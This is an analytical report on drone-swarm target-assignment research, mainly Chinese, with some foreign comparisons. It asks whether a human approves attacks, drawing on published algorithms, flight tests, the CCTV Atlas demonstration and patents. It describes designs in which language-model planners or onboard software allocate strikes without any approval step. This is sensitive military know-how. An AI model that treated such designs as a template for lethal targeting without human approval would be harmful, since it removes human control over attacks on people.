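In Shi and colleagues' design, a drone without authorization stays at the third stage and does not launch. The published procedure has no time limit and no branch for a refusal, so the drone may keep waiting until the pilot gives it another task. An automatic manoeuvre to avoid danger can interrupt the wait, but the drone then resumes its previous task. Not launching without authorization is a cautious default, provided that the drone correctly recognizes whether it has authorization.

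In Zhang Jiandong and colleagues' design, the pilot chooses a plan at the start, and the system uses weights inferred from that choice for all later reallocation. Reallocation can therefore continue without contact with the pilot. However, the pilot cannot choose again, even when in contact. The paper gives no default plan for a pilot who fails to make the initial choice.

Under Zou and colleagues' rules, a unit that has finished its current command waits for another and automatically responds to nearby targets in the meantime. Armed units on the move also respond automatically to targets along their route. Attacks could therefore continue even if the planner stopped sending commands. Such an interruption is plausible, because in the tests the program reached the language models through an outside service whose response times varied.

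### The six questions

| Question | Shi and colleagues | Zhang Jiandong and colleagues | Zou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the target list? | Radar on the aircraft and drones; the pilot names targets from it | The authors, as ten incoming aircraft | Sensors, which add every opposing unit in range |
| Who sets the target values? | The pilot, by judgement; no numbers | Formulas for two threats, weighted according to the pilot's choice | The authors, in the prompt; a user can add priorities |
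| Where does the computation of the assignment run? | Nowhere; the pilot assigns, and the drones interpret | In one search before the mission; by contract net afterwards | In one language model, reached over a network in the tests |
| Is there an approval step? | Yes, before each launch | The pilot chooses the first plan; none after that | None |
| Who decides when a new target appears or a drone is lost? | The pilot, or a default behaviour that still needs launch approval; no procedure for a lost drone | After a loss, the software, using the inferred weights | The language model, every 30 seconds |
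| How did the authors test it? | Simulation, one engagement | Simulation, with three choices made by the authors | Simulation, 50 runs per method |

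## Flight tests, patents and demonstrated systems

All the test results so far come from simulation. Chinese teams also fly real swarms, but mostly to test formation flying. Zong, Wang and colleagues at Tianjin University concluded in a 2017 review that flight tests had achieved only formation flight under simple radio conditions, and that task allocation was still too slow for real-time use. Formation flight has remained a common subject since, as in *Multi-UAV cooperative formation control and flight test verification* (2024).

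The assignment problem in formation flying is to give each aircraft a place in the pattern, so a formation test doesn't show how a swarm divides targets among its aircraft.

### The flights of the National University of Defense Technology

*Mission Oriented Miniature Fixed-wing UAV Swarms* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes flights of up to 21 small fixed-wing aircraft in a test area of five square kilometres. All 21 took off one after another within 110 seconds. They flew in three groups of seven, each with two leaders and five followers. Their average distance from their intended positions stayed around 10 metres as the swarm grew from 3 aircraft to 21.

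Each aircraft carries a 450-gram box of electronics that includes a computer for recognizing targets and planning. The computer's software also allocates tasks. When a mission arrives, the software forms a group of cooperating aircraft, breaks the mission into tasks and divides them among the group. It reallocates tasks if it detects a conflict. In a tracking mission, it is meant to decide which aircraft follows which target.

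This design leaves the choice of allocation algorithm open. Liu Zhihong and his co-authors write that market-based or optimization-based methods would fit, and they cite the original CBBA paper as an example of a market-based method. They don't identify the method they used in flight.

In the target experiment, three aircraft used their cameras to look for a real object on the ground, combined their estimates of its position and circled it at a radius of 100 metres, spaced 120 degrees apart. When a building hid the object from one aircraft, the others could still see it. The experiment involved no attack. It was a demanding test of recognition and tracking, but it hardly tested target assignment, because all three aircraft went to the same target. A useful test of assignment would need at least two targets, and preferably too few aircraft to cover them all.

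*Coordinated flight control of miniature fixed-wing UAV swarms* (Wang, Shen et al., 2019) describes the ground station used in the same team's formation flights. A single commander in a vehicle plotted trajectories, monitored the aircraft and sent high-level commands. In the wider design, such commands include "search targets" and "track targets". For a tracking mission, a person sets the search area and the aircraft find the target within it, without being given its exact position. Each aircraft also has a separate manual control link for emergencies.

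### Beihang's wolf-inspired method

Duan Haibin's group at Beihang University has modelled task allocation on the way grey wolves hunt. Peng, Duan and colleagues (2021) turn a wolf pack's ranks and cooperative hunting into rules for reallocating a swarm's tasks. They report that, in simulation, the method balances resources better and is more effective for various ratios of drones to tasks.

Liang, Hou and colleagues (2020) write in *Review on Evaluation and Theoretical Methods of Unmanned Swarm Test* that Beihang has studied swarm formation, target assignment and tracking both in theory and in flight tests. They cite two 2017 papers as evidence, one on close formation flight inspired by wild geese and the other on flocking inspired by homing pigeons. Neither title mentions target assignment, and a search found no published flight test of the wolf-inspired method. The citations don't establish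 that Beihang has flight-tested an assignment algorithm, though it may have done so without publishing the results.

Liang and colleagues also mention a flight test by China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned defence company, reported in 2017. The aircraft launched in quick succession, assembled in the air, formed groups for several targets and carried out an encirclement. Dividing a swarm among several targets is closer to target assignment than anything in the university's published flights. Liang and colleagues give the test only one sentence in their review and do not say whether the aircraft worked out the groups themselves or followed a plan loaded before take-off.

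### Testing between simulation and flight

Some laboratories connect real components to simulated aircraft. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), led by Zhang Dong, who also worked on the grouped contract net and HG-STR, built such a rig at Northwestern Polytechnical University. It has a real flight controller, radio data link and planning computer, while software simulates the fixed-wing aircraft. Researchers can use a rig like this to check whether a planner runs fast enough on its intended hardware, but they would need to add real images to test whether a camera would recognize a vehicle under a net.

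Chinese researchers also lack an agreed way to judge the results. Liang and colleagues found in 2020 that most demonstrations used a test environment built for one scenario and one algorithm. They argued that evaluators should look for the inputs that make an algorithm fail, and that simulation should be followed by operational trials. A 2024 review by Zhao, Yu and colleagues still described unclear measures, vague standards and outdated methods. *Research on the Comprehensive Test Standard for UAV Swarm* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2025) was still proposing a framework for the standards. Without a common test, developers may use "successful allocation" to mean different things, such as every target being assigned a drone or every drone arriving.

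### The Atlas demonstration

On 25 March 2026, the state broadcaster China Central Television (CCTV) showed what it called the first full-process demonstration of Atlas, a drone swarm system. Atlas consists of a launch vehicle called Swarm-2, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. Swarm-2, which bears CETC's logo, carries 48 fixed-wing drones and launches them at three-second intervals. According to CCTV's *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026), one operator can control up to 96 drones, the full load of two launch vehicles.

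The test range had three targets that looked alike, one of them a command vehicle. According to CCTV, Atlas carried out reconnaissance, identified the command vehicle, opened its launcher and sent drones to strike it. An engineer, Zhang Wei, says, "Our drone swarm has autonomously identified the command vehicle." He then announces an "autonomous strike", and the film shows a drone approaching and hitting the target.

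This is a direct claim that the machine selected the target from three candidates. But someone had presumably told it to hit a command vehicle, and the commentary does not explain who did so or when. In the algorithms' terms, a person may have set the target values by naming a type of vehicle, while the software decided which object belonged to that type. Army Recognition's *China’s New Atlas Drone Swarm System Demonstrates How Algorithm-Driven Warfare Becomes Operational* (2026) refers to the "intended" command vehicle, which fits this reading. However, the trade site's account of the test relies on Chinese state media and adds no independent evidence.

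CCTV's script describes no approval step, but the film shows an operator at work and a screen with the "designated target", either of which could be part of a review that the script leaves out. Launching all 48 drones from one vehicle takes over two minutes, long enough for a person who needs ten seconds per attack to check a dozen. At that pace, a lone operator in charge of 96 separate attacks would need 16 minutes, too long to check each one during the launch.

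The film is also weak evidence of how well Atlas identifies targets. A system that chose at random among three objects would be right a third of the time, and the film shows one success. CCTV doesn't report how many attempts the team made or whether the software had seen those particular vehicles before.

Atlas may well have an advanced method of allocating tasks, but a strike on one target requires little allocation. CCTV says that operators can vary the types of drone and their launch order, for example by sending reconnaissance drones first or electronic warfare drones ahead of the attackers. This is task allocation in a broad sense, and people could decide much of it before launch. CCTV's script doesn't cover how the drones would divide ten targets among themselves, or which targets they would leave out if there were too few drones.

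### A manufacturer's claim of mastery

Later in 2026, CETC's Intelligent Technology Research Institute published an article assessing Chinese drone swarms. The state-run newspaper Global Times reported that the institute claims China has "fully mastered" the coordination of large fixed-wing swarms, including formation changes, path planning and dynamic task allocation. The institute says tactical innovation and "adaptive game optimization" against an adversary are still being explored.

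"Game" here has its mathematical meaning, a situation in which each side's best choice depends on the other's. A planner can reallocate a lost drone's targets quickly and still perform badly against an opponent who has worked out its rule. If the swarm always sends its spare drones to the highest-value target, the opponent can set out a decoy that looks valuable. An institute could therefore correctly claim to have mastered reallocation on a test range and still have no reliable way to deal with such an opponent.

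The institute belongs to the group whose logo is on the Atlas launch vehicle, so the claim comes from a manufacturer whose own group sells the technology. The newspaper's report gives no test results, error rates or algorithm names to support the word "mastered". Duan Haibin, who has less reason to advertise a finished product, called autonomous swarm control a bottleneck problem in a 2025 preface to a special issue that covered task allocation among other subjects. But he was describing the whole field, and a special issue also needs an unsolved problem to justify it.

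The institute acknowledges that swarms still have trouble with small targets against cluttered backgrounds and that coordination among air, ground and sea vehicles is incomplete. It says mixed swarms will become viable after further breakthroughs. Several published algorithms assume drones with different abilities, so they may be ahead of what the manufacturer thinks it can field. Alternatively, the institute may count drones with the same airframe but different payloads as one kind, which would explain how Atlas can already combine reconnaissance and attack.

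The institute claims that swarms can already see through camouflage, screen targets and locate them by combining data from several drones. This would let the software build a target list as well as assign drones to it. The report on the article doesn't mention a person confirming the list. The institute also criticizes the industry for hype and calls for more realistic drills, which suggests it considers existing demonstrations insufficient.

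### Hawks, doves and the most vulnerable attacker

*China trains AI-controlled weapons with learning from hawks, coyotes*, a January 2026 Wall Street Journal review of patents, tenders and papers, describes a method Beihang engineers patented in April 2024. The engineers studied how hawks select prey and trained defending drones to single out the most vulnerable attacker. The attacking drones learned to dodge like doves. In a simulated five-on-five fight, the defenders destroyed all the attackers in 5.3 seconds.

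The rule chooses the target that is easiest to destroy, which may not be the one that matters most. Suppose attacker A would do 10 points of damage and a defender has a 0.3 chance of stopping it, while attacker B would do 3 points and the chance is 0.8. Targeting A prevents 3 points of damage on average and targeting B prevents 2.4, but a rule based only on vulnerability would select B. Removing the most vulnerable attackers quickly may still be good tactics if it frees defenders for the rest. The Journal describes the rule only in outline, so the patented method may include other factors.

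The reported result can't settle this, because the defenders destroyed every attacker. A harder test would have more attackers than the defenders could stop, and would measure the damage done by those that got through.

Engineers fix the selection rule in advance, as with the modes built into Patriot. Approving each choice would be impractical in a five-second fight, so a person can realistically only set the conditions for switching the system on and limit the area it defends.

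Justin Bradley, an aerospace engineer at North Carolina State University, told the Journal that the Beihang model reflects real drone flight better than simpler animal-inspired models do, but he called the work a relatively minor advance. He also said that drones can't yet perceive one another well enough and therefore depend on radio links that are easy to disrupt.

Tenders are evidence of what the PLA wants to buy. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the Journal that a tender doesn't necessarily mean the PLA has acquired a system or ever will. Patents are similarly limited as evidence, since an inventor can patent a method that nobody puts into a weapon.

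### Links between the algorithms and the systems

Some links between task allocation research and demonstrated systems are documented. Shen Lincheng co-wrote the 2008 ant colony method for task assignment and both 2019 papers on the 21-aircraft flights. The software used in those flights can accept a published allocator such as CBBA. The Swarm-2 launch vehicle carries the logo of CETC, whose institute claims to have mastered dynamic task allocation.

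Any link between a published algorithm and Atlas is an inference. CCTV mentions "swarm-control algorithms", but neither it nor Global Times names one. A co-author of Beihang's multi-round auction paper works at the Nanjing Research Institute of Electronics Technology, which is also part of CETC, so engineers elsewhere in the group could easily have learned of the method. But that institute specializes in radar, and a shared parent company does not show that Atlas uses the auction. A technical description of the Atlas planner, or flight records showing how its drones divided several targets, would be much better evidence.

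### The six questions

| Question | National University of Defense Technology flights | Atlas | Beihang hawk method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the target list? | A person gives a search area; the aircraft find the target | The system picks out the target; CCTV does not say who chose the type | The researchers, as five attackers |
| Who sets the target values? | Nobody; there was one target | Not stated | A built-in preference for vulnerable attackers |
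| Where does the computation of the assignment run? | On the aircraft by design | Not stated | Not stated |
| Is there an approval step? | None described; no attack took place | None described | None described |
| Who decides when a new target appears or a drone is lost? | The onboard software by design; no such test reported | Not stated | Not stated |
| How did the developers test it? | In flight, with three aircraft tracking one target | In a filmed demonstration with one strike | Simulation, five against five |

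## What a published algorithm can show about who chooses targets

Most of the Chinese designs described so far have no step at which a person accepts an assignment. A weapon built on one of them could still include that step. Its absence from the published design is evidence about the weapon only if the researchers would have mentioned a person had they expected one to be involved.

How much a paper's omission of human approval reveals about a weapon depends on how often papers omit it when the weapon does require approval. Suppose, using invented numbers, that human approval is missing from every paper whose algorithm is used in a weapon that doesn't require it, and from nine in ten papers whose algorithm is used in a weapon that does. A reader who starts at even odds and then reads a paper that omits approval should put the chance that the weapon doesn't require it at 1/(1 + 0.9), or about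 53 per cent. If only half the papers for weapons that require approval omitted it, the chance would be about 67 per cent.

Reading more papers adds less evidence than their number suggests, because researchers who learned the same formulation tend to leave out the same things. Ten papers would raise the 53 per cent to 74 if each were independent evidence, but the tenth adds little to the first.

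### When silence is informative

The inference is strongest when researchers explain why no person is involved. *Autonomous Teaming and Task Collaboration for Multi-Agent Systems in Dynamic Environments*, the contract-net design for "combat units", assumes that fighting may have disrupted the command structure, so waiting for a commander would defeat the design's purpose.

Bi and colleagues object that centralized methods overload a control centre and depend on it, and Mammadov and colleagues call a central command node a single point of failure and a communication bottleneck. In both cases, the "centre" is a computer through which every message has to pass. The presence or absence of such a computer does not show whether a person approves an attack, because an officer could approve a plan that the drones had worked out among themselves, and a central computer could launch weapons without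 human approval.

Engineers usually model whatever constrains their design, which also supports the inference. Swarm planners account for fuel, turning circles, deadlines and the number of radio hops between drones. If an officer took ten seconds to approve each change, that would delay the swarm far longer than most of the reallocation algorithms do, and a faster algorithm would help little. Researchers who expected that delay would have good reason to model it.

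This argument applies to changes made in flight. A review before the mission doesn't change the mathematics, so the planner's designers have no reason to mention it. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the absence of any such review in Xia and colleagues' abstract on pre-allocation. The same omission is more informative in Qin and colleagues' work on a contract net, which reassigns attacks during the mission.

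### What an assignment paper leaves out

The main objection to the inference is that an assignment paper isolates one mathematical problem from a longer process. In *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026), Vladimir Norkin of the Glushkov Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv presents a model for planning the defence of important sites against air attack. The model has no commander, but it has no radar or launch crew either. Leaving out radar does not imply that Ukraine intends to defend itself without it, and the same applies to the commander. The model takes the attack as known, or as a set of scenarios with a probability for each, so something outside it must supply that information.

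Approval could also happen outside a model. An officer might remove entries from the target list before the algorithm receives it, or another program might show the finished plan to an officer before sending it to the drones. The published equations would be the same whether or not anyone made these checks.

Chinese reviews define the subject in a similarly narrow way. In *Overview on Task Allocation Methods for Cooperative Multi-target Attack*, from the proceedings of a 2021 Chinese conference on swarm intelligence, Zhou, Zhang and Tang write that "mission planning is divided into task allocation and path planning". Neither part includes the decision to attack, and their abstract does not mention commanders. Jia and Wang describe mission planning as the top-level planning for using a swarm. It matches drones to tasks according to the situation, the task requirements and the drones' characteristics.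 Those requirements could come from a commander's order or a configuration file.

Zhai, He and colleagues (2023) review auctions and contract nets in *Research review of task allocation for unmanned swarm based on market mechanism*. All four work at the Command and Control Engineering College of the PLA's Army Engineering University in Nanjing. In their abstract they praise these methods for rigorous derivation, light computation and tolerance of different network sizes and layouts, but they do not mention command. Given where they work, they presumably did not overlook it and more likely treat it as a separate subject.

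*Architecture and key technologies of intelligent cooperative IOODA technology system* (Dong, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a Beihang University review of swarm architecture, cites the reviews by Jia and Wang, Bi and colleagues, and Zhai and colleagues alongside work on secure networking, target recognition, threat assessment and predicting an opponent's intentions. One cited article covers threat assessment for underwater vehicles with a human in the loop, and another covers an "AI military staff" that supports a commander's decisions. This range suggests that the allocation papers cover only one component of a larger system, though the evidence is weak because a reference list is not a system design.

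Alan Manne published an early version of the weapon-target problem in 1958. His model included target values, probabilities and a stock of weapons, but no commander. People gave the order to launch missiles at the time, so the absence of a person from the model did not mean that the weapons operated without one. However, Manne's formula was a planning aid, while a program on a drone can act on its own result, so this precedent is more relevant to plans made before a mission than to changes in flight.

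The absence of a person from a published algorithm is therefore only weak evidence about whether an approval step exists. Researchers can include a person's choices in the mathematics. *Intelligent Three Level Learning Architecture for Autonomous UAV Swarms* (2026), a search-and-rescue design, separates tasks set by the mission operator from tasks that the swarm discovers, and uses a constant to give the operator's tasks priority. In the earlier CBBA example, drone 2 dropped task B, worth 5, for a new task worth 9. If B had come from an officer and such tasks earned a bonus of more than 4, the drone would have kept it.

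### Three papers from outside China

If only Chinese research left out the person, papers from elsewhere should include one. Three recent papers allow a comparison: Norkin's, an Australian one and a German one. The Australian paper presents an algorithm by Mammadov and colleagues at Adelaide University and the government's Defence Science and Technology Group. The German paper, *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (Autenrieb and Ostermann, 2025), comes from the German Aerospace Center in Braunschweig and uses a language model to assign interceptors to incoming targets.

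| Question | Mammadov and colleagues (Australia) | Autenrieb and Ostermann (Germany) | Norkin (Ukraine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the target list? | The authors, at random; each agent sees part of it | The authors, as ten incoming targets | The author, as a known attack or a set of scenarios |
| Who sets the target values? | The authors, at random | The authors, as threat levels and asset priorities; the language model weighs them | The author; one version needs no values |
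| Where does the computation of the assignment run? | On the agents by design | In one central program that queries a language model | In one program, on a laptop |
| Is there an approval step? | None | None | None |
| Who decides when a new target appears or a drone is lost? | No procedure; changing situations are future work | The language model, at regular intervals | No procedure |
| How did the authors test it? | Simulation, 100 random cases in each comparison | Simulation, one scenario | One numerical example |

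In Mammadov and colleagues' method, each agent lists the changes to its own weapons that would improve the plan. The agents accept the best change, discard any that conflict with it, and continue down the combined list. Two changes conflict if they involve the same weapon or the same target. A second weapon on a target adds less than the first, so separate bids would overstate the joint gain. People appear in the procedure only as "users", who may stop the bidding early to reduce the number of messages.

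Mammadov and colleagues also write in their introduction that better assignment algorithms minimize collateral damage. But their formula adds up only the value of the surviving targets and the cost of the weapons used, so endangering bystanders does not change a plan's score. The algorithm therefore lacks a safeguard claimed in the introduction, which is a reason to be equally careful with promises of full autonomy in the introductions to Chinese papers.

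Autenrieb and Ostermann describe their system as "decision support", which implies that someone else makes the decision. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025) uses the same label for a trained program that ranks incoming drones. But in the German simulation, the program checks only the format of the model's answer before sending the interceptors. If the answer is malformed, the program queries the model again, and after repeated failures it uses a conventional solver rather than referring the decision to an operator. The engagement lasts 290 seconds, and an operator who spent ten seconds on each of the ten assignments would need 100 seconds, so lack of time does not by itself explain the operator's absence.

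The method in the German paper also makes it harder to find out who set the priorities. Autenrieb and Ostermann stress that it needs no predefined weights, but they still express preferences when they prompt the model to favor short distances and protect high-priority assets. Nobody can tell from the wording how much weight each preference carries. The trained network in the Chinese HG-STR design raises the same difficulty.

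Norkin's model leaves more room for explicit human choices. If the relative value of the sites is hard to estimate, the planner can instead maximize the chance of stopping every attacker. The planner can also cap the probability that a particular target survives. In the worked example, a laptop assigns up to 65 weapons to 14 targets in about 0.19 seconds, and three of the targets keep a 64 to 80 per cent chance of surviving because the available weapons work poorly against them. One of those three would still have a 32 per cent chance of surviving even if every weapon were assigned to it. A commander who demanded a 90 per cent chance of destroying that target would get no plan until someone relaxed the demand, and Norkin does not say who would do so.

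These three papers show that researchers outside China also leave out the person, which counts against treating the omission as distinctively Chinese. Three papers are too few to show that it is equally common elsewhere. Even if only half of non-Chinese papers left the person out, three chosen at random would all do so one time in eight, and these three were not chosen at random. Both literatures also include designs that give an operator a role, such as Clare and colleagues' scheduler in the non-Chinese literature.

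The comparison has two other weaknesses. The German and Ukrainian papers deal with defence against incoming weapons, while many of the Chinese designs plan attacks. A mistaken interception is usually less serious than a mistaken attack on the ground, and there may be less time to ask for human approval. Also, only the German paper's algorithm revises its plan during the engagement, so the comparison provides the least evidence about changes in flight, where a paper's failure to mention human approval is most informative.

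Researchers in several countries may leave out the approval step because they assume someone else will add it, or because they are all working towards weapons that don't need one.

### Affiliation, funding and open publication

An author's military affiliation shows that an armed force employs someone who studies the problem. It also makes colleagues who build or buy weapons more likely to hear of the method. It does not show that those colleagues have adopted the method, or what they would add to it. Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group funded Mammadov and colleagues' work, and two of its staff are co-authors, but few readers would take the paper as Australia's policy on who may authorize an attack. The same caution applies to Beihang's paper on a multi-round auction, which has a co-author at a PLA unit.

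Funding is an even less reliable guide, and someone who sorted these three papers by funder would misjudge what at least two of them are about. The National Natural Science Foundation of China and Shaanxi Province, both civilian bodies, funded Zhou, Zhang and Tang's overview, which has "attack" in its title. A defence innovation programme funded the paper by Zhai and colleagues, whose abstract mentions no weapon. Norkin's paper on air defence, from a country under air attack, was part of a project on optimization methods for machine learning and control.

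Open publications are also limited as evidence because they are likely to leave out sensitive details. An auction formula reveals little, but an account of who can release a weapon, over which radio link and with what fallback would help an opponent. An armed force with an approval step would therefore have reason to keep the details out of a journal, and one that had abandoned approval would also have reasons not to publish them. China's stated diplomatic position at the United Nations distinguishes unacceptable autonomous weapons from acceptable ones, but it does not describe any particular planner.

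Published algorithms are much better evidence of what is technically possible than of who would choose targets in practice. If a method reallocates targets in simulation without human input, the assignment step can run without a person under the simulated conditions, but a government could still require a person to be involved.

### How the choice of papers affects the answer

A search for "task allocation algorithm" finds papers in which an algorithm allocates the tasks, while a search for "human in the loop", like the Chinese searches that found the three operator designs, finds papers that give a person a role. Neither search shows what share of Chinese research includes a person.

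Zhai and colleagues published in *Application Research of Computers*, a monthly that covers algorithms, software and networks, so its readers would expect an account of computation. *Autonomous Teaming* cites work on command and control, including a 2024 article on future air combat from the journal *Command Information System and Technology* and a 2012 survey of how task allocation methods apply to the field. A sample of papers from command and control journals would probably mention commanders more often.

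Press attention adds a further bias, because reporters pick out papers with dramatic claims. HG-STR's reported kill rate made headlines, whereas a method that paused for an officer's approval might have gone unnoticed. Researchers may also describe an approval step only in the full article, so its absence from the abstract is weaker evidence than its absence from the whole paper.

A fairer comparison would take every assignment paper, Chinese and non-Chinese, from a fixed set of journals over the same years. Readers would apply the six questions to the full texts without knowing which country each paper came from. The comparison should count reallocation in flight separately from planning before a mission. About a hundred papers from each group would be enough to detect a fairly large difference, such as 95 per cent leaving the person out in one group and 85 per cent in the other. The result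 would still describe how researchers write, and linking it to weapons would require other documents.

### Evidence that would settle the question

The most direct technical evidence would be an interface specification, which lists the messages that pass between the planner, the operator's screen and the drones. The important details are whether a drone needs a release message before it attacks, what it does while it waits, and whether the permission expires or carries over to a different target. There is no approval step at that point if the planner's output goes straight to the drones, as in Autenrieb and Ostermann's simulation. A required release message is an approval step, although the specification may not show whether a person or another program sends it.

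Test reports could show who approves attacks and how carefully. A log would need to record when the planner proposed each attack, when the operator answered and how often the operator refused. An operator who accepted 200 proposals in a row, at two seconds each, would satisfy the specification while checking very little. The most revealing test would cut the operator's link during a mission to see whether the swarm held its attacks or continued.

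Procurement requirements come earlier and are easier to find, because armed forces sometimes publish tenders. A clause requiring an operator to confirm each target would suggest an approval step. If a tender required the swarm to keep attacking for 20 minutes after losing contact, operators would probably not be approving each target individually, though an officer might have approved a list in advance.

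The same software may also run with or without human approval of targets. An operator could switch approval on for a mission near a town and off for one at sea, and the interface specification would be the same. Doctrine on release authority would then matter most, because it would set who may turn approval off, whether an officer can authorize a whole class of targets or an area in advance, and for how long. Units may not follow written doctrine, so the best evidence would be the doctrine together with records of exercises in which units had to apply it.
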